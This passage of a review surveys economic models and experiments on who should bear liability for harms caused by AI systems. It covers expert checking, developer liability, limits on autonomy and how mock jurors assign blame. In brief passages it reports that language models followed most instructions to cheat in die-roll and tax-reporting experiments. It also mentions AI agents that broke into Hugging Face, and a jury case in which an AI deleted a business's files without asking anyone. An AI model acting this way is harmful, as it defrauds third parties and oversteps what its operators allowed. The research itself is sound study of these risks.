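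If the customer can pay only a quarter of any loss, the safer machine saves them just $50 a year, and the manufacturer may not build it. Hay and Spier's solution is residual manufacturer liability, under which the manufacturer pays whatever the customer cannot. The safer machine would then save the manufacturer $150 a year in damages, and the customer would still pay $50 for the added safety, so the manufacturer's total gain would again be $200. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, describe this as a second-best solution. The customer still pays only a quarter of the harm and so has too little reason to be careful.

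### An expert who can check the AI

A hospital can usually pay for a patient's injury, but it may not know how much a developer spent on making its AI system accurate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines the case where this spending is hidden. The developer's customer is an expert, such as a doctor, an architect or a lawyer, who both operates and uses the AI. The expert chooses between a safe course that earns nothing and harms nobody, such as prescribing an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky course always benefits the expert, but in bad circumstances it harms a third party by more than the expert gains. Nobody knows the circumstances beforehand.

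The developer first decides in secret how much to spend on reliability, and sets a price. The expert then decides whether to buy a recommendation from the AI. Reliability is the probability that the AI draws on sound information, in which case its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can check for a hallucination, at a cost, before deciding what to do. An expert who finds one ignores the recommendation and decides using only what they knew before buying it.

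Suppose the risky course earns the expert 100, but there is a 20% chance of bad circumstances, in which it causes harm of 1,000. Suppose also that checking the AI's output costs 20 and catches every hallucination, and that the expert's reputation is not at stake. Without AI, an expert who must pay for the harm would expect to gain 100 and pay 200, and so would choose the safe course.

Now suppose the AI recommends the risky course and its reliability is 0.5. Given the recommendation, the chance of bad circumstances falls from 20% to 7.7%, so an expert who follows it without checking expects to earn about 23 after damages. An expert who checks finds the recommendation sound 61.5% of the time, takes the risky course only then, and expects to earn 61.5 before the cost of the check. Checking therefore raises expected earnings by about 38, well above its cost of 20.

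If reliability is 0.9, the chance of bad circumstances after the same recommendation is only 1.3%. Following the recommendation blindly earns 87 and checking raises this to 93.5, so the check is now worth about 6.5, and the expert skips it.

If a system is good enough to follow unchecked, a check is worth 100 × (1 − r)/(1 + 0.6r), where r is the system's reliability. The fraction is the chance that a favourable recommendation is a hallucination, and 100 is the expert's expected loss from taking the risky course with no useful information. The value of a check falls to 20, the cost of checking, when reliability reaches about 0.71.

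| Reliability of the AI | What a fully liable expert does | Chance of harm per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Takes the safe course whatever the AI recommends | None |
| 0.14 to 0.71 | Checks every favourable recommendation | None |
| Just above 0.71 | Follows favourable recommendations unchecked | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | Follows favourable recommendations unchecked | 1% |

### What it means that the expert stops checking

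In this example, a better AI can lead to more accidents. As reliability passes 0.71, the share of decisions that cause harm jumps from zero to nearly 3%, and it returns to zero only when the AI is perfect. By the usual standard of economics, though, the expert is right to stop checking. At a reliability of 0.9, checking would prevent an expected 10 of harm per decision, but it would take about 15 in effort, and the expert would give up another 5 in gains after finding hallucinations. De Chiara and colleagues show more generally that, in their model, an expert who pays for all the harm makes the efficient choice about both checking and acting.

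Full liability does not guarantee that a human will keep watching an AI system, so a policymaker who wants constant supervision would have to require it. If the expert stops checking the system, that does not prove the system has become too dangerous to use unsupervised. Whether it has depends on whether the expert's expected payment covers the harm.

In the example, an expert will check at some level of AI reliability only if a bad outcome would cost them at least 625 in damages or lost reputation. Suppose the law makes the expert liable for the full 1,000, but only half of the victims ever collect. The expert then expects a bad outcome to cost 500 and never checks, however poor the AI is. At 500, the risky course breaks even without any useful information, so discovering a hallucination is worth nothing. A modest gap in enforcement can thus remove all the checking that liability was supposed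 to produce. Dividing the harm equally between expert and developer has the same effect.

### Who should pay when accuracy is hidden

Another disadvantage of making the expert liable is that the developer then spends nothing on reliability. The expert cannot see this spending, so the price they pay depends on how reliable they believe the AI to be. Whatever they believe, the developer earns more by not spending. The expert foresees this and pays only for the reliability that anyone can get from existing technology.

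A liable developer does invest in reliability. With the same figures, each extra percentage point saves it 1 in expected damages per decision if the expert follows favourable recommendations unchecked. But the expert will never check, because they now owe nothing for following the AI's advice and have no reputation to lose.

Suppose existing technology provides a reliability of 0.5. If the expert is liable, the developer leaves it there, the expert checks, and their expected joint gain is 27 per decision. If the developer is liable, suppose it spends 10 per decision to raise reliability to 0.7, because this saves it 20 in damages and any further improvement would cost more than it saved. The expert stops checking, and the joint gain is 31 after damages and the investment. Developer liability is slightly better, even though it leads to harm in 3% of decisions and expert liability leads to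 none. If the developer could only afford to reach 0.6, at a cost of 5, the joint gain would be 23, and expert liability would be better.

De Chiara and colleagues prove that expert liability can be the better rule only where it causes the expert to check. In their example, this requires a starting reliability between 0.14 and 0.71, and developer liability is always better near the top of that range. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves, from making the expert pay while human checking is essential to making the developer pay once it no longer is. They rank the rules by the combined profits of expert and developer, which measure the benefit to society only if victims receive full compensation. Anyone who thinks preventing an injury is better than paying for it will want to keep the expert liable for longer.

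Human checking and technical accuracy can also undermine each other. If a liable developer knows that its customers will catch most hallucinations, it has less to gain from preventing them, and it has nothing to gain if they catch them all. Better methods for supervising AI may therefore make the AI less accurate, and in some cases this loss of accuracy is inefficient.

When an expert's reputation is at stake, the absence of liability can make her more restrictive about using AI. A surgeon who bears no liability may still fear that a failed operation will damage her reputation. If she knows she won't bother to check the AI, she may decide not to use it at all, whereas a liable surgeon would have used it and checked.

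A compromise is to hold the developer liable if the expert checked, and the expert liable otherwise. This gives experts a strong reason to check, but in the model they check too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. Courts would also need proof that the expert checked, and perhaps of what the check found. Once the AI is reliable enough that experts stop checking anyway, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to invest.

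Most of the case for developer liability in this model depends on the assumption that others can't see how much the developer spends. De Chiara and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that training data and model architecture are often proprietary. But an operator can notice a system's mistakes without seeing its training data. Hospitals and law firms can test a system on old cases and cancel their subscription if it performs badly. Because the model includes only a single sale, it leaves out the risk of losing customers this way, so its prediction that the developer will invest nothing is probably too bleak. If everyone can see how accurate the AI is, making the expert liable produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking, which is essentially Hay and Spier's result.

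Publishing trustworthy test results could therefore partly substitute for developer liability. But the two may be hard to combine if Ramakrishnan is right that developers who fear lawsuits avoid tests that might produce damaging evidence.

### Users who trust the AI too much

The expert in that model may not see the developer's spending but correctly works out how reliable the AI is. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, consider users who overestimate the AI's reliability. In their model, the AI predicts a fact, such as whether a patient has cancer. The user decides whether to buy the prediction and how much effort to put into judging what follows from that fact, such as whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. A bad decision may harm a third party. If users judge the AI's reliability correctly, making them fully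 liable is best, for the reason Hay and Spier gave.

When users trust an AI too much, they make too little effort, and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake. Because it can charge more when the AI seems better to them, it may invest too little in real accuracy, or sometimes too much, depending on how users perceive each improvement. A manufacturer that pays part of the damages has a direct reason to reduce prediction errors. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability generally, though not always, moves accuracy closer to the best level, and that under certain conditions it also leads users to make more effort.

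Overtrust would also weaken the effect of liability on the expert in the earlier example. Suppose the AI's reliability is 0.5 but the expert believes it is 0.9. The expert thinks a check is worth 6.5 when it is worth 38, and so does not check. The expert would check only if damages for a bad outcome rose from 1,000 to more than 2,000. Moving some of the liability to the developer would not reduce checking, because the expert already does not check, and it would give the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate.

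All this assumes that users overtrust AI, but the studies that Obidzinski and Oytana cite have mixed results. Managers relied too much on an AI's advice, while radiologists relied too little on theirs.

### How much autonomy a system gets

An expert who checks an AI's recommendation still makes the final decision, but with an AI agent, someone has to decide which actions need a person's approval. That decision is a capability boundary. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models it most closely. In the paper's model, a company chooses how much of a task its product performs without the user and how much to spend on safety research. The example is a self-driving car, where either the human or the AI can cause an accident that harms a third party. The AI also carries an extreme risk, meaning harm so large that nobody could realistically be made to pay for all of it.

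In the version published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua find that the law can reduce excessive autonomy by making companies pay damages greater than the harm when an AI causes an ordinary accident. This can benefit society even if it leads companies to do less safety research.

Suppose an AI agent can make payments without asking for approval. This ability is worth $50 million a year, all of which goes to the developer. It also causes $30 million a year in ordinary losses and adds a small risk of a financial disaster that the developer could never pay for, with an expected cost of $40 million a year. Society would be $20 million better off if the agent had to ask for approval. But a developer that pays only for the ordinary losses still makes $20 million, so it doesn't require approval. If courts doubled the damages for ordinary losses, the developer would lose $10 million by allowing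 unapproved payments, so it would require approval.

This is one of the few results in the theory of AI liability in which a company responds by limiting what its system may do. But the company would also remove another ability that earned $50 million and caused $30 million in ordinary losses, even if it carried no risk of disaster, and society would lose the $20 million that ability was worth.

Extra damages also do nothing to encourage research that deals only with the extreme risk. Suppose $5 million of research would eliminate the risk of a financial disaster. The benefits of free payments would then exceed all their costs by $15 million. But the research would not change the developer's bill for ordinary losses, so the developer would never pay for it. Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk, and that regulation limiting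 that risk can do better. In their model, liability works well when research reduces the AI's risks in general.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) reach the opposite conclusion about autonomy. They consider an AI that handles some situations alone and hands the rest to its user, who pays less attention as the AI becomes more capable. In their numerical example, a manufacturer can develop a system that needs user intervention 60% of the time or one that needs it 20% of the time, and harm occurs only when the user intervenes. Each intervention causes an expected harm of 20 with the first system and 30 with the second, because the user is less attentive. But the second system needs so many fewer interventions that total expected harm falls from 12 to 6.

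The more autonomous system costs 25 to develop and the less autonomous one costs 5. If users pay for the harm, the manufacturer chooses less autonomy, because it earns 11 from the less autonomous system and 7 from the more autonomous one. If the manufacturer pays, it chooses more autonomy, because it earns 1 from the more autonomous system and loses 1 on the less autonomous one.

Those profits assume a price low enough for everyone to buy. A quarter of the users in the example ignore the harm that their own inattention may cause, so they will pay less for the AI. If the manufacturer is liable, it can raise the price and sell only to the rest, which increases its profit on the more autonomous system from 1 to 2. Obidzinski and Oytana use this to warn that liability may slow the spread of AI. However, the same calculation for the less autonomous system gives a profit of 5.5, so a manufacturer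 that could choose its price would sell that system to fewer people. The example therefore supports the warning, but in it liability increases autonomy only if the price stays low. The paper relies on its general model for the broader claim.

The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the human or the machine causes more of the harm. A liable company will shift work towards whichever causes less of the harm it has to pay for. If distracted drivers cause the accidents, that means more automation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage while acting alone, which is closer to Chen and Hua's case. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2025) compare combinations of liability rules for a robot that can run autonomously or under human control. They find that the effect on autonomy also depends on the size of the market,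 and that extensive use of strict liability is never the best combination.

### Liability along the supply chain

Most AI products involve several businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their services, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Next, the firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Tsoy initially assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

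The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it has to share the benefit with them. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $60,000 and save each of ten travel agencies $10,000. If the provider can recover only half of the $100,000 total through higher fees, it will not make the improvement. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but they have no way to do so when each bargains separately. Competition, by contrast, may lead the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals.

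Tsoy finds that changing how the law divides liability between the provider and the operator affects neither safety spending nor anyone's profits, as long as the total stays the same. If the law moves some of the liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the damages it now expects to pay. A travel agency that used to pay $10 in damages per thousand conversations might instead pay $4 in damages and $6 more in fees.

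Adding liability does affect safety in Tsoy's model, unlike dividing existing liability differently. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment in safety, but it also makes the business less profitable and therefore smaller, which discourages that investment. Investment rises if extra training can prevent most of the accidents, and may fall if many of them would happen anyway. A minimum safety standard never reduces investment in this model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

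Tsoy's result about dividing liability seems to contradict De Chiara and colleagues, who find that it matters a great deal who pays. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what the parties can see and negotiate. Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, and in the version with provider liability the two sides also bargain over the firm's own safety spending, so the fee can reward safety whoever is liable. In the other model, the expert never sees the investment, so the price cannot reward it, and no contract can make the expert check. A developer's promise to cover its customers' legal losses would also change who ends up paying. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to do this for copyright claims may commit it to invest more in avoiding infringement.

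When a firm downloads an open-weight model, no provider is making improvements that benefit many firms at once, so Tsoy's model predicts that safety will generally be lower. The firm also controls the system's limits, so nearly all of liability's deterrent effect depends on whether the firm can pay damages.

### What each result depends on

| Result | Main assumptions | What changes if they fail |
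|---|---|---|
| Hay and Spier: liability for the customer alone is enough | The customer can pay and can see how safe the product is | The manufacturer has too little reason to make the product safe |
| De Chiara and colleagues: developer liability is better unless experts need a reason to check | Investment is hidden, there is one developer, and both parties can pay | If accuracy is visible, expert liability is best |
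| Obidzinski and Oytana, on advice: sharing liability can help | Users overestimate the AI's accuracy, and both parties can pay | If users judge it correctly, they should bear all the liability |
| Obidzinski and Oytana, on inattention: manufacturer liability increases autonomy | The AI outperforms its users, and the harm happens when humans intervene | If the AI acting alone causes the harm, liability favours less autonomy |
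| Chen and Hua: damages above the actual harm reduce excessive autonomy efficiently | Safety research reduces the AI's risks in general | If research targets only the extreme risk, regulation can do better |
| Tsoy: dividing existing liability changes only the fees | Firms are alike, see the provider's investment and can bargain over safety, and accidents are not catastrophic | If investment is hidden, fees cannot reward it and it matters who is liable |

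## Experiments on whether people respond to liability

The economic models all assume that people who expect to pay for harm take that payment into account. Accident records are a poor test because wealth, technology and much else change along with the law. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) review the evidence in *Does Tort Deter?* and find it inconclusive. In an experiment, researchers can change the law and hold everything else constant. Only a few such experiments exist, and the ones that test liability directly do not involve AI.

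### The threat of having to pay

For *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to take various risks, such as letting house guests use a boat without life jackets. Each student got one of four versions of the survey at random. In one version, the act had no legal consequences, and in another it might bring a large criminal fine. In a third, no law or rule forbade the act, but the student might be sued and have to pay for any injury. The fourth did not mention the law. The threat of a fine made students say they were much less likely to take the risk, but the threat of a lawsuit made little or no difference.

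The legal scholar John Goldberg objected to the survey's wording in a review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Tort law has a rule against carelessness, but students read in the survey that there was none. They may have concluded that the act was acceptable as long as they paid for the damage.

An experiment with real money gives some support to Goldberg's objection. Eisenberg and Engel (2016), in *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, separated three things that a court does when it finds someone negligent: it states what people should do, it blames the defendant for falling short, and it makes the defendant pay. One subject chose how much of a risky activity to carry out, and a passive partner bore the possible losses. Mark Geistfeld, who reviewed the experiment for Jotwell, reports how many subjects chose the amount that maximized their own profit at each stage:

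| What subjects faced | Share maximizing their own profit |
|---|---|
| Only the possible profits and losses | 86% |
| The researchers also announced the socially desirable amount | 65% |
| Those who exceeded it and caused a loss had a 50% chance of an audit and a reprimand | 58% |
| Those whom the audit caught also had to compensate the partner | 33% |

Damages account for 25 points of the 53-point fall, the reprimand for 7, and the announcement for 21, even though no one enforced it. Eisenberg and Engel found no significant evidence that subjects were simply reluctant to hurt someone, and the steps had much the same effect when a computer replaced the victim.

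Geistfeld doubts that the announcement would have as much effect outside the laboratory. The profits and losses followed complicated formulas, and the first instructions covered only how subjects could maximize their own profit, so many may have seen the task as an investment problem with no moral side until the announcement. The announcement also coincided with a switch from a single decision to 50 rounds. The effect of damages is easier to interpret, since the final step added only the duty to pay.

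### When the law works only half of the time

The accident model predicts that people will take too little care when they have to pay for only some of the accidents they cause. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, tested this with 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg. In each round, players in groups of four each chose between two actions. The harmless action earned the player 6 points. The harmful one earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 points, depending on luck, and took 4 points away from each of the other three players. The harmful action was therefore better for the group only when it earned 20 or 22 points.

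Some groups played without any law. Others played under strict liability, where anyone who chose the harmful action owed the other players their full 12 points, or under negligence, where a player owed this only if the action was bad for the group. The computer enforced these rules either every time or with a probability of one half.

| Law | Chose the harmful action when it earned 14 | When it earned 16 |
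|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 97% |
| Negligence, half enforced | 54% | 75% |
| Strict liability, half enforced | 42% | 64% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% |

Full enforcement stopped most of the wasteful harm, as the theory predicts. When players had only an even chance of having to pay for the harm, the theory predicts that liability would stop none of it, because a player who gained 14 points and had an even chance of paying 12 could expect to keep 8, which is more than the harmless action paid. Yet the share of players who chose the harmful action fell by between 22 and 46 percentage points. Risk aversion could explain this only if the players were far more cautious than people usually are in experiments.

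Deffains and colleagues think that liability made the players care more about each other. They estimate that without a law, a player would give up 0.28 points to spare the others one point of uncompensated loss. The figure rose to 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. When they allowed for differences between individuals, the gap between the two liability rules mostly disappeared, but both stayed well above the figure for no law. This is some evidence against Goldberg's view that people treat a bare duty to pay as a fee, because strict liability sets no standard of conduct and still worked at least as well as negligence.

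Strict liability also put some players off actions that were good for the group. When the harmful action earned 20 points and the law always applied, 94% of players chose it under negligence but only 83% under strict liability. The one in six who held back under strict liability would have collected the whole benefit and come out ahead after paying compensation, and they knew that the others would be fully compensated. Their choice is therefore not explained by the economic argument that strict liability makes AI developers too restrictive because they cannot collect all the benefits. They may have feared disapproval, which players could express after each round and aimed at whoever caused harm, whether or not the harm was worthwhile.

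The share of people who restrain themselves without any law varies greatly between experiments. In this one, at most 12% did so when the harmful action was wasteful. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) studied firms that could invest in safety to make an accident less likely, and about half of their subjects took care even with no liability. When so many people already take care voluntarily, liability can add less.

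### When several parties share the damages

Courts often hold a whole group liable for one injury, partly in the belief that this deters everyone in it. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) found that it can instead encourage people to cause harm. In the paper's example, a factory can earn $24 from producing limestone or $35 from producing cement. Cement production causes $24 of pollution damage to a neighbour, however many factories do it, and the polluters split the bill equally. A lone polluter keeps $11 after paying, and two polluters keep $23 each, so they would earn more from limestone. But three polluters keep $27 each and four keep $29 each, which is more than they would earn from limestone.

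More than 200 people faced choices like this in groups of five, where four could cause the harm and the fifth was the victim. They said what they would do depending on how many others joined in, and also made a choice without knowing what the others would do. In the version without a story about factories, very few were willing to cause the harm alone or with one other person, but 92% were willing if two others joined and 96% if three did. These shares were higher than among subjects who faced no liability. Most subjects also chose the harmful action when they did not know whether enough others would join to make it profitable.

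Dillbary and colleagues suggest that compensation eased people's consciences. Subjects who faced liability knew that the victim would get the money back, and they rated the harmful activity as fairer as more people took part.

Three cement factories earn $105 and do $24 of damage, leaving $81, while three limestone factories earn $72. By the usual standard of economics, they should make cement, so the result does not show that group liability produces waste. The example also depends on the damage staying the same as more factories join. If each factory added another $24 of damage, splitting the bill would save them nothing, and none of them would make cement.

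Sharing liability becomes a bigger problem when one party gets most of the benefit, as may easily happen with AI. Suppose an agent can make payments without approval, which causes an expected $100,000 of harm a year. The operator gains $40,000 a year from this ability, and the model's developer, a data provider and a hosting company gain $5,000 each. Society would be better off without it, since the total benefit is only $55,000. But if the four companies split the damages equally, the operator pays $25,000 and still profits, so it keeps the ability switched on. The other three lose $20,000 each, but the operator controls the permission, so they would have to persuade or pay it to switch the ability off.

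A court could avoid this by dividing the damages according to each company's contribution to the harm, as one of the Future of Life Institute's model bills proposes. The operator would have reason to require approval once its share passed 40%. But courts would have to work out how much each company contributed, which is hard when a model, its training data and its permissions all played a part.

In the experiment, no subject could prevent the harm alone, because any of the other three could still cause it. The developer or operator of an AI agent, however, can often prevent harm alone, so making one of them pay most of the damages may be enough.

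### What people ask a machine to do

In the game Deffains and colleagues designed, concern for others partly made up for weak enforcement. People may feel less of this concern when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this question. In the first, 597 people saw ten private die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Cheating carried no penalty.

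Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to use a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, and about half were when they chose example data to train the machine. Of those who had only a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", 15% set it for full accuracy. A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

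Köbis and colleagues explain that the dial lets people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine how to cheat. This may also weaken liability, because a person who sets a dial to "profit" leaves no written order to lie and could plausibly deny expecting the machine to lie. The AI Agent Accountability Act would require proof of what an operator knew about an agent's hacking, and vague instructions would make that harder to prove.

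The share of honest users in this experiment was five times as high with explicit rules as with the dial, which shows how much a system's design can matter. A company that replaced the dial with rules would limit what its customers could ask for. But the researchers chose the designs here, and they had no profits to lose by picking the stricter one, as a company might.

In later experiments, people gave written instructions to a human or an AI agent. In the die-roll task, they asked both kinds of agent to cheat about equally. In a second task, they had to report earnings taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They asked the AI to cheat slightly more in this task, telling it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

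The agents themselves differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

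Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. The ban worked best at the end of the user's message. A developer cannot write a separate ban for every kind of cheating its customers might think of. An operator with one narrow use for a model could more easily do so, which is a reason to put some of the liability on operators.

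### Who gets the blame

Other experiments measure whom people blame when an AI system is involved. The results are relevant to who will face liability, since victims decide whom to sue and American juries often decide who was at fault. They do not show how anyone responds to liability.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating to a machine. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles that determined another participant's pay. Each could rely on their own answers or on those of an agent, which was either another participant or an algorithm that made about as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

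Even after failures, people gave small rewards on average. In the group with the algorithm, people who failed with their own answers received an average of €0.85, while those whose algorithm failed received €1.30. In the group with human agents, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference small enough to be chance. Using the algorithm therefore seems to have offered some protection, but the evidence is weak. The €0.45 difference was barely statistically significant, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differed.

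Subjects did not take advantage of this leniency. In the algorithm group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, and this difference could also be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues warn that companies might exploit the leniency once they learn of it, and see this as a reason to hold companies liable for the harm their AI systems do.

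*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of bank employees that suggest the opposite. The studies described an employee and a teammate, either a colleague or an AI system, who had handled loan applications badly, for instance by discriminating against applicants or lending more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which of the two had made the mistake. Participants (302, 602, 296 and 601 in the four studies) divided responsibility between them on a scale from 0 to 100.

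Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. They did so whether they imagined being the employee or judged someone else, and whether the case involved a filing error or falsified records. Part of the reason seems to be that they thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions. The effect was fairly large in three of the studies and small in the first, where people with an AI teammate still took slightly less than half of the responsibility.

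The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compared a machine's failure with the person's own failure, and a person who had delegated the puzzle clearly hadn't got it wrong themselves. In the bank stories, both teammates might have been at fault, and participants were less willing to put half of the blame on a machine than on a human colleague. But the bank studies did not let participants blame the company that built the AI or the bank that decided to use it, which are the defendants with the most money in a lawsuit.

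A mock-jury study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, published in November 2026, did include the company that deployed the AI. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's files after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, a confidential manuscript leaked because an editor had given it to an AI system. Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI, then divided it again after learning that the law does not allow an AI system to be at fault.

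In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them put 65% of the fault for the deleted files on the AI because it had not checked with anyone first. In the second round, participants had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues report that participants shifted at least some of it to the user or the victim in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI.

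That figure overstates the shift because it includes any increase in the user's or victim's share, even when a participant scaled up everyone's share to bring the total to 100%. After allowing for this, the user or the victim still received more than their original proportion in 27% of the verdicts. In two of the four cases, the company also had no causal role in the harm, so it is hard to say that it should have absorbed the AI's share.

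When participants do shift blame, the shifts can be large. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim of the manuscript leak, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the victim got 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If the loss was $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the company would owe $30,000, instead of the $55,000 it would have owed had it taken on the AI's share from the first round. Its incentive to restrict the system would shrink accordingly. The victim would receive $15,000 less in compensation, and even less if the user could not pay.

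Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, the victim can collect all of the compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault, so the company would have to pay for a user who had no money. The rule would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, and they shifted it to the victim alone in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

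One objection to the rule is that jurors might invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The study tested this in a third round by explaining how various liability rules would use shares of fault to determine who pays. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 when participants had not been told about the threshold. One participant raised the company's share of the fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this with a fact that was not in the case. Overall, explaining the thresholds made verdicts that favoured the victim about 4 percentage points more common.

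People who supervise AI systems also judge their own responsibility, and their judgment depends on how much choice the system leaves them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The available actions always included the right one in the first nine emergencies, but every action led to a crash in the tenth.

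Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action also made better and faster decisions, because the AI had in effect decided for them. They could still reject the action, but hardly anyone did. Narrowing the choice from six actions to two or four did not significantly improve accuracy.

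The design that produced the fewest crashes also left the human the least to decide. Damages would put little useful pressure on an operator in that position, although real operators have sometimes taken the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. The company that chose the design would be a better target for liability. But participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same regardless of how many actions were available to them.

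### From laboratory subjects to companies

Most of these subjects were students or members of online panels, and the money at stake was small. The players in Québec and Strasbourg earned about €19 on average, and ten die rolls paid at most 60 cents. The law students, the bank participants and the mock jurors judged hypothetical cases. These experiments are reasonable evidence about AI users, who are often individuals with little knowledge of the law. The mock jurors were also the kind of people who serve on real juries, though they heard no lawyers and did not deliberate.

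Companies may respond to liability more or less strongly than these subjects did. A company has lawyers to estimate its chances of paying, so it may respond to a threat that a law student reading a vague description would ignore. But its managers may care less about strangers or about a standard that nobody enforces. The restraint that subjects showed under half-enforced rules is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do. Damages that are certain and larger than the gain are more likely to affect companies as they affected the subjects, because that effect requires only that the decision-maker wants to keep the money.

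Even that assumes that the person who decides also pays, as the subjects who faced liability did. In a company, one person usually decides and another pays, but none of the experiments separated the two roles.

The experiments also didn't let people who faced liability set limits on what an AI system could do. Subjects facing damages chose between two actions, or decided how much of a risky activity to carry out. In the die-roll experiments, subjects chose what to ask of a machine, but the researchers wrote the bans. In the drone experiment, the AI restricted the human. The German experiment came closest, because subjects chose whether to use an algorithm, but the possible penalty was a stranger's disapproval.

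The missing experiment, on whether liability makes people restrict an AI system, would be easy to design. Subjects could run a business with an AI agent and decide which accounts it may use, how much it may spend and which actions need approval, with each restriction costing them some profit. They could also buy insurance or put a warning on the product, which would cost less. The researchers would vary who pays for accidents and how often, and count how many subjects restricted the agent instead of relying on insurance or a warning.

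## What liability did to manufacturers' products

Manufacturers have faced lawsuits over injuries for more than a century, and their managers make decisions with money at stake. In the 1960s and 1970s, American courts began to hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and the number of lawsuits rose sharply over the next two decades. If liability makes products safer, injuries should have fallen faster as lawsuits increased. Lawyers and economists still disagree about whether injuries did fall faster.

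### Whether the lawsuits made products safer

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell, the economists behind the L/q formula, argued that liability probably adds little safety for many widely sold products. They don't doubt that liability can deter. But manufacturers already have other reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators ban or recall them, so only the additional safety that liability produces counts in its favour.

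A company's sales can fall sharply when customers think its product is dangerous. Seven people died in 1982 after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after a bacterial outbreak killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later found the drivers at fault. Polinsky and Shavell concede that customers often miss harms that are rare, delayed or hard to trace to a product.

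Several studies cover the years when lawsuits multiplied. George Priest found that the growth in product liability had no discernible effect on accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s. John Graham found no sign that liability had reduced motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988. Richard Manning found that the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus stayed essentially the same, even though lawsuits against its makers rose from an average of two a year in 1978 to 1980 to 217 a year in 1985 to 1987. Two studies of small aircraft likewise found no improvement in safety attributable to a ninefold rise in manufacturers' liability costs.

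Graham also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that none of the improvements that followed had required liability, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. Ford changed the tank after heavy publicity and a federal investigation. It also modified older cars that the new federal standards did not cover, even though plaintiffs might have treated this as an admission of guilt.

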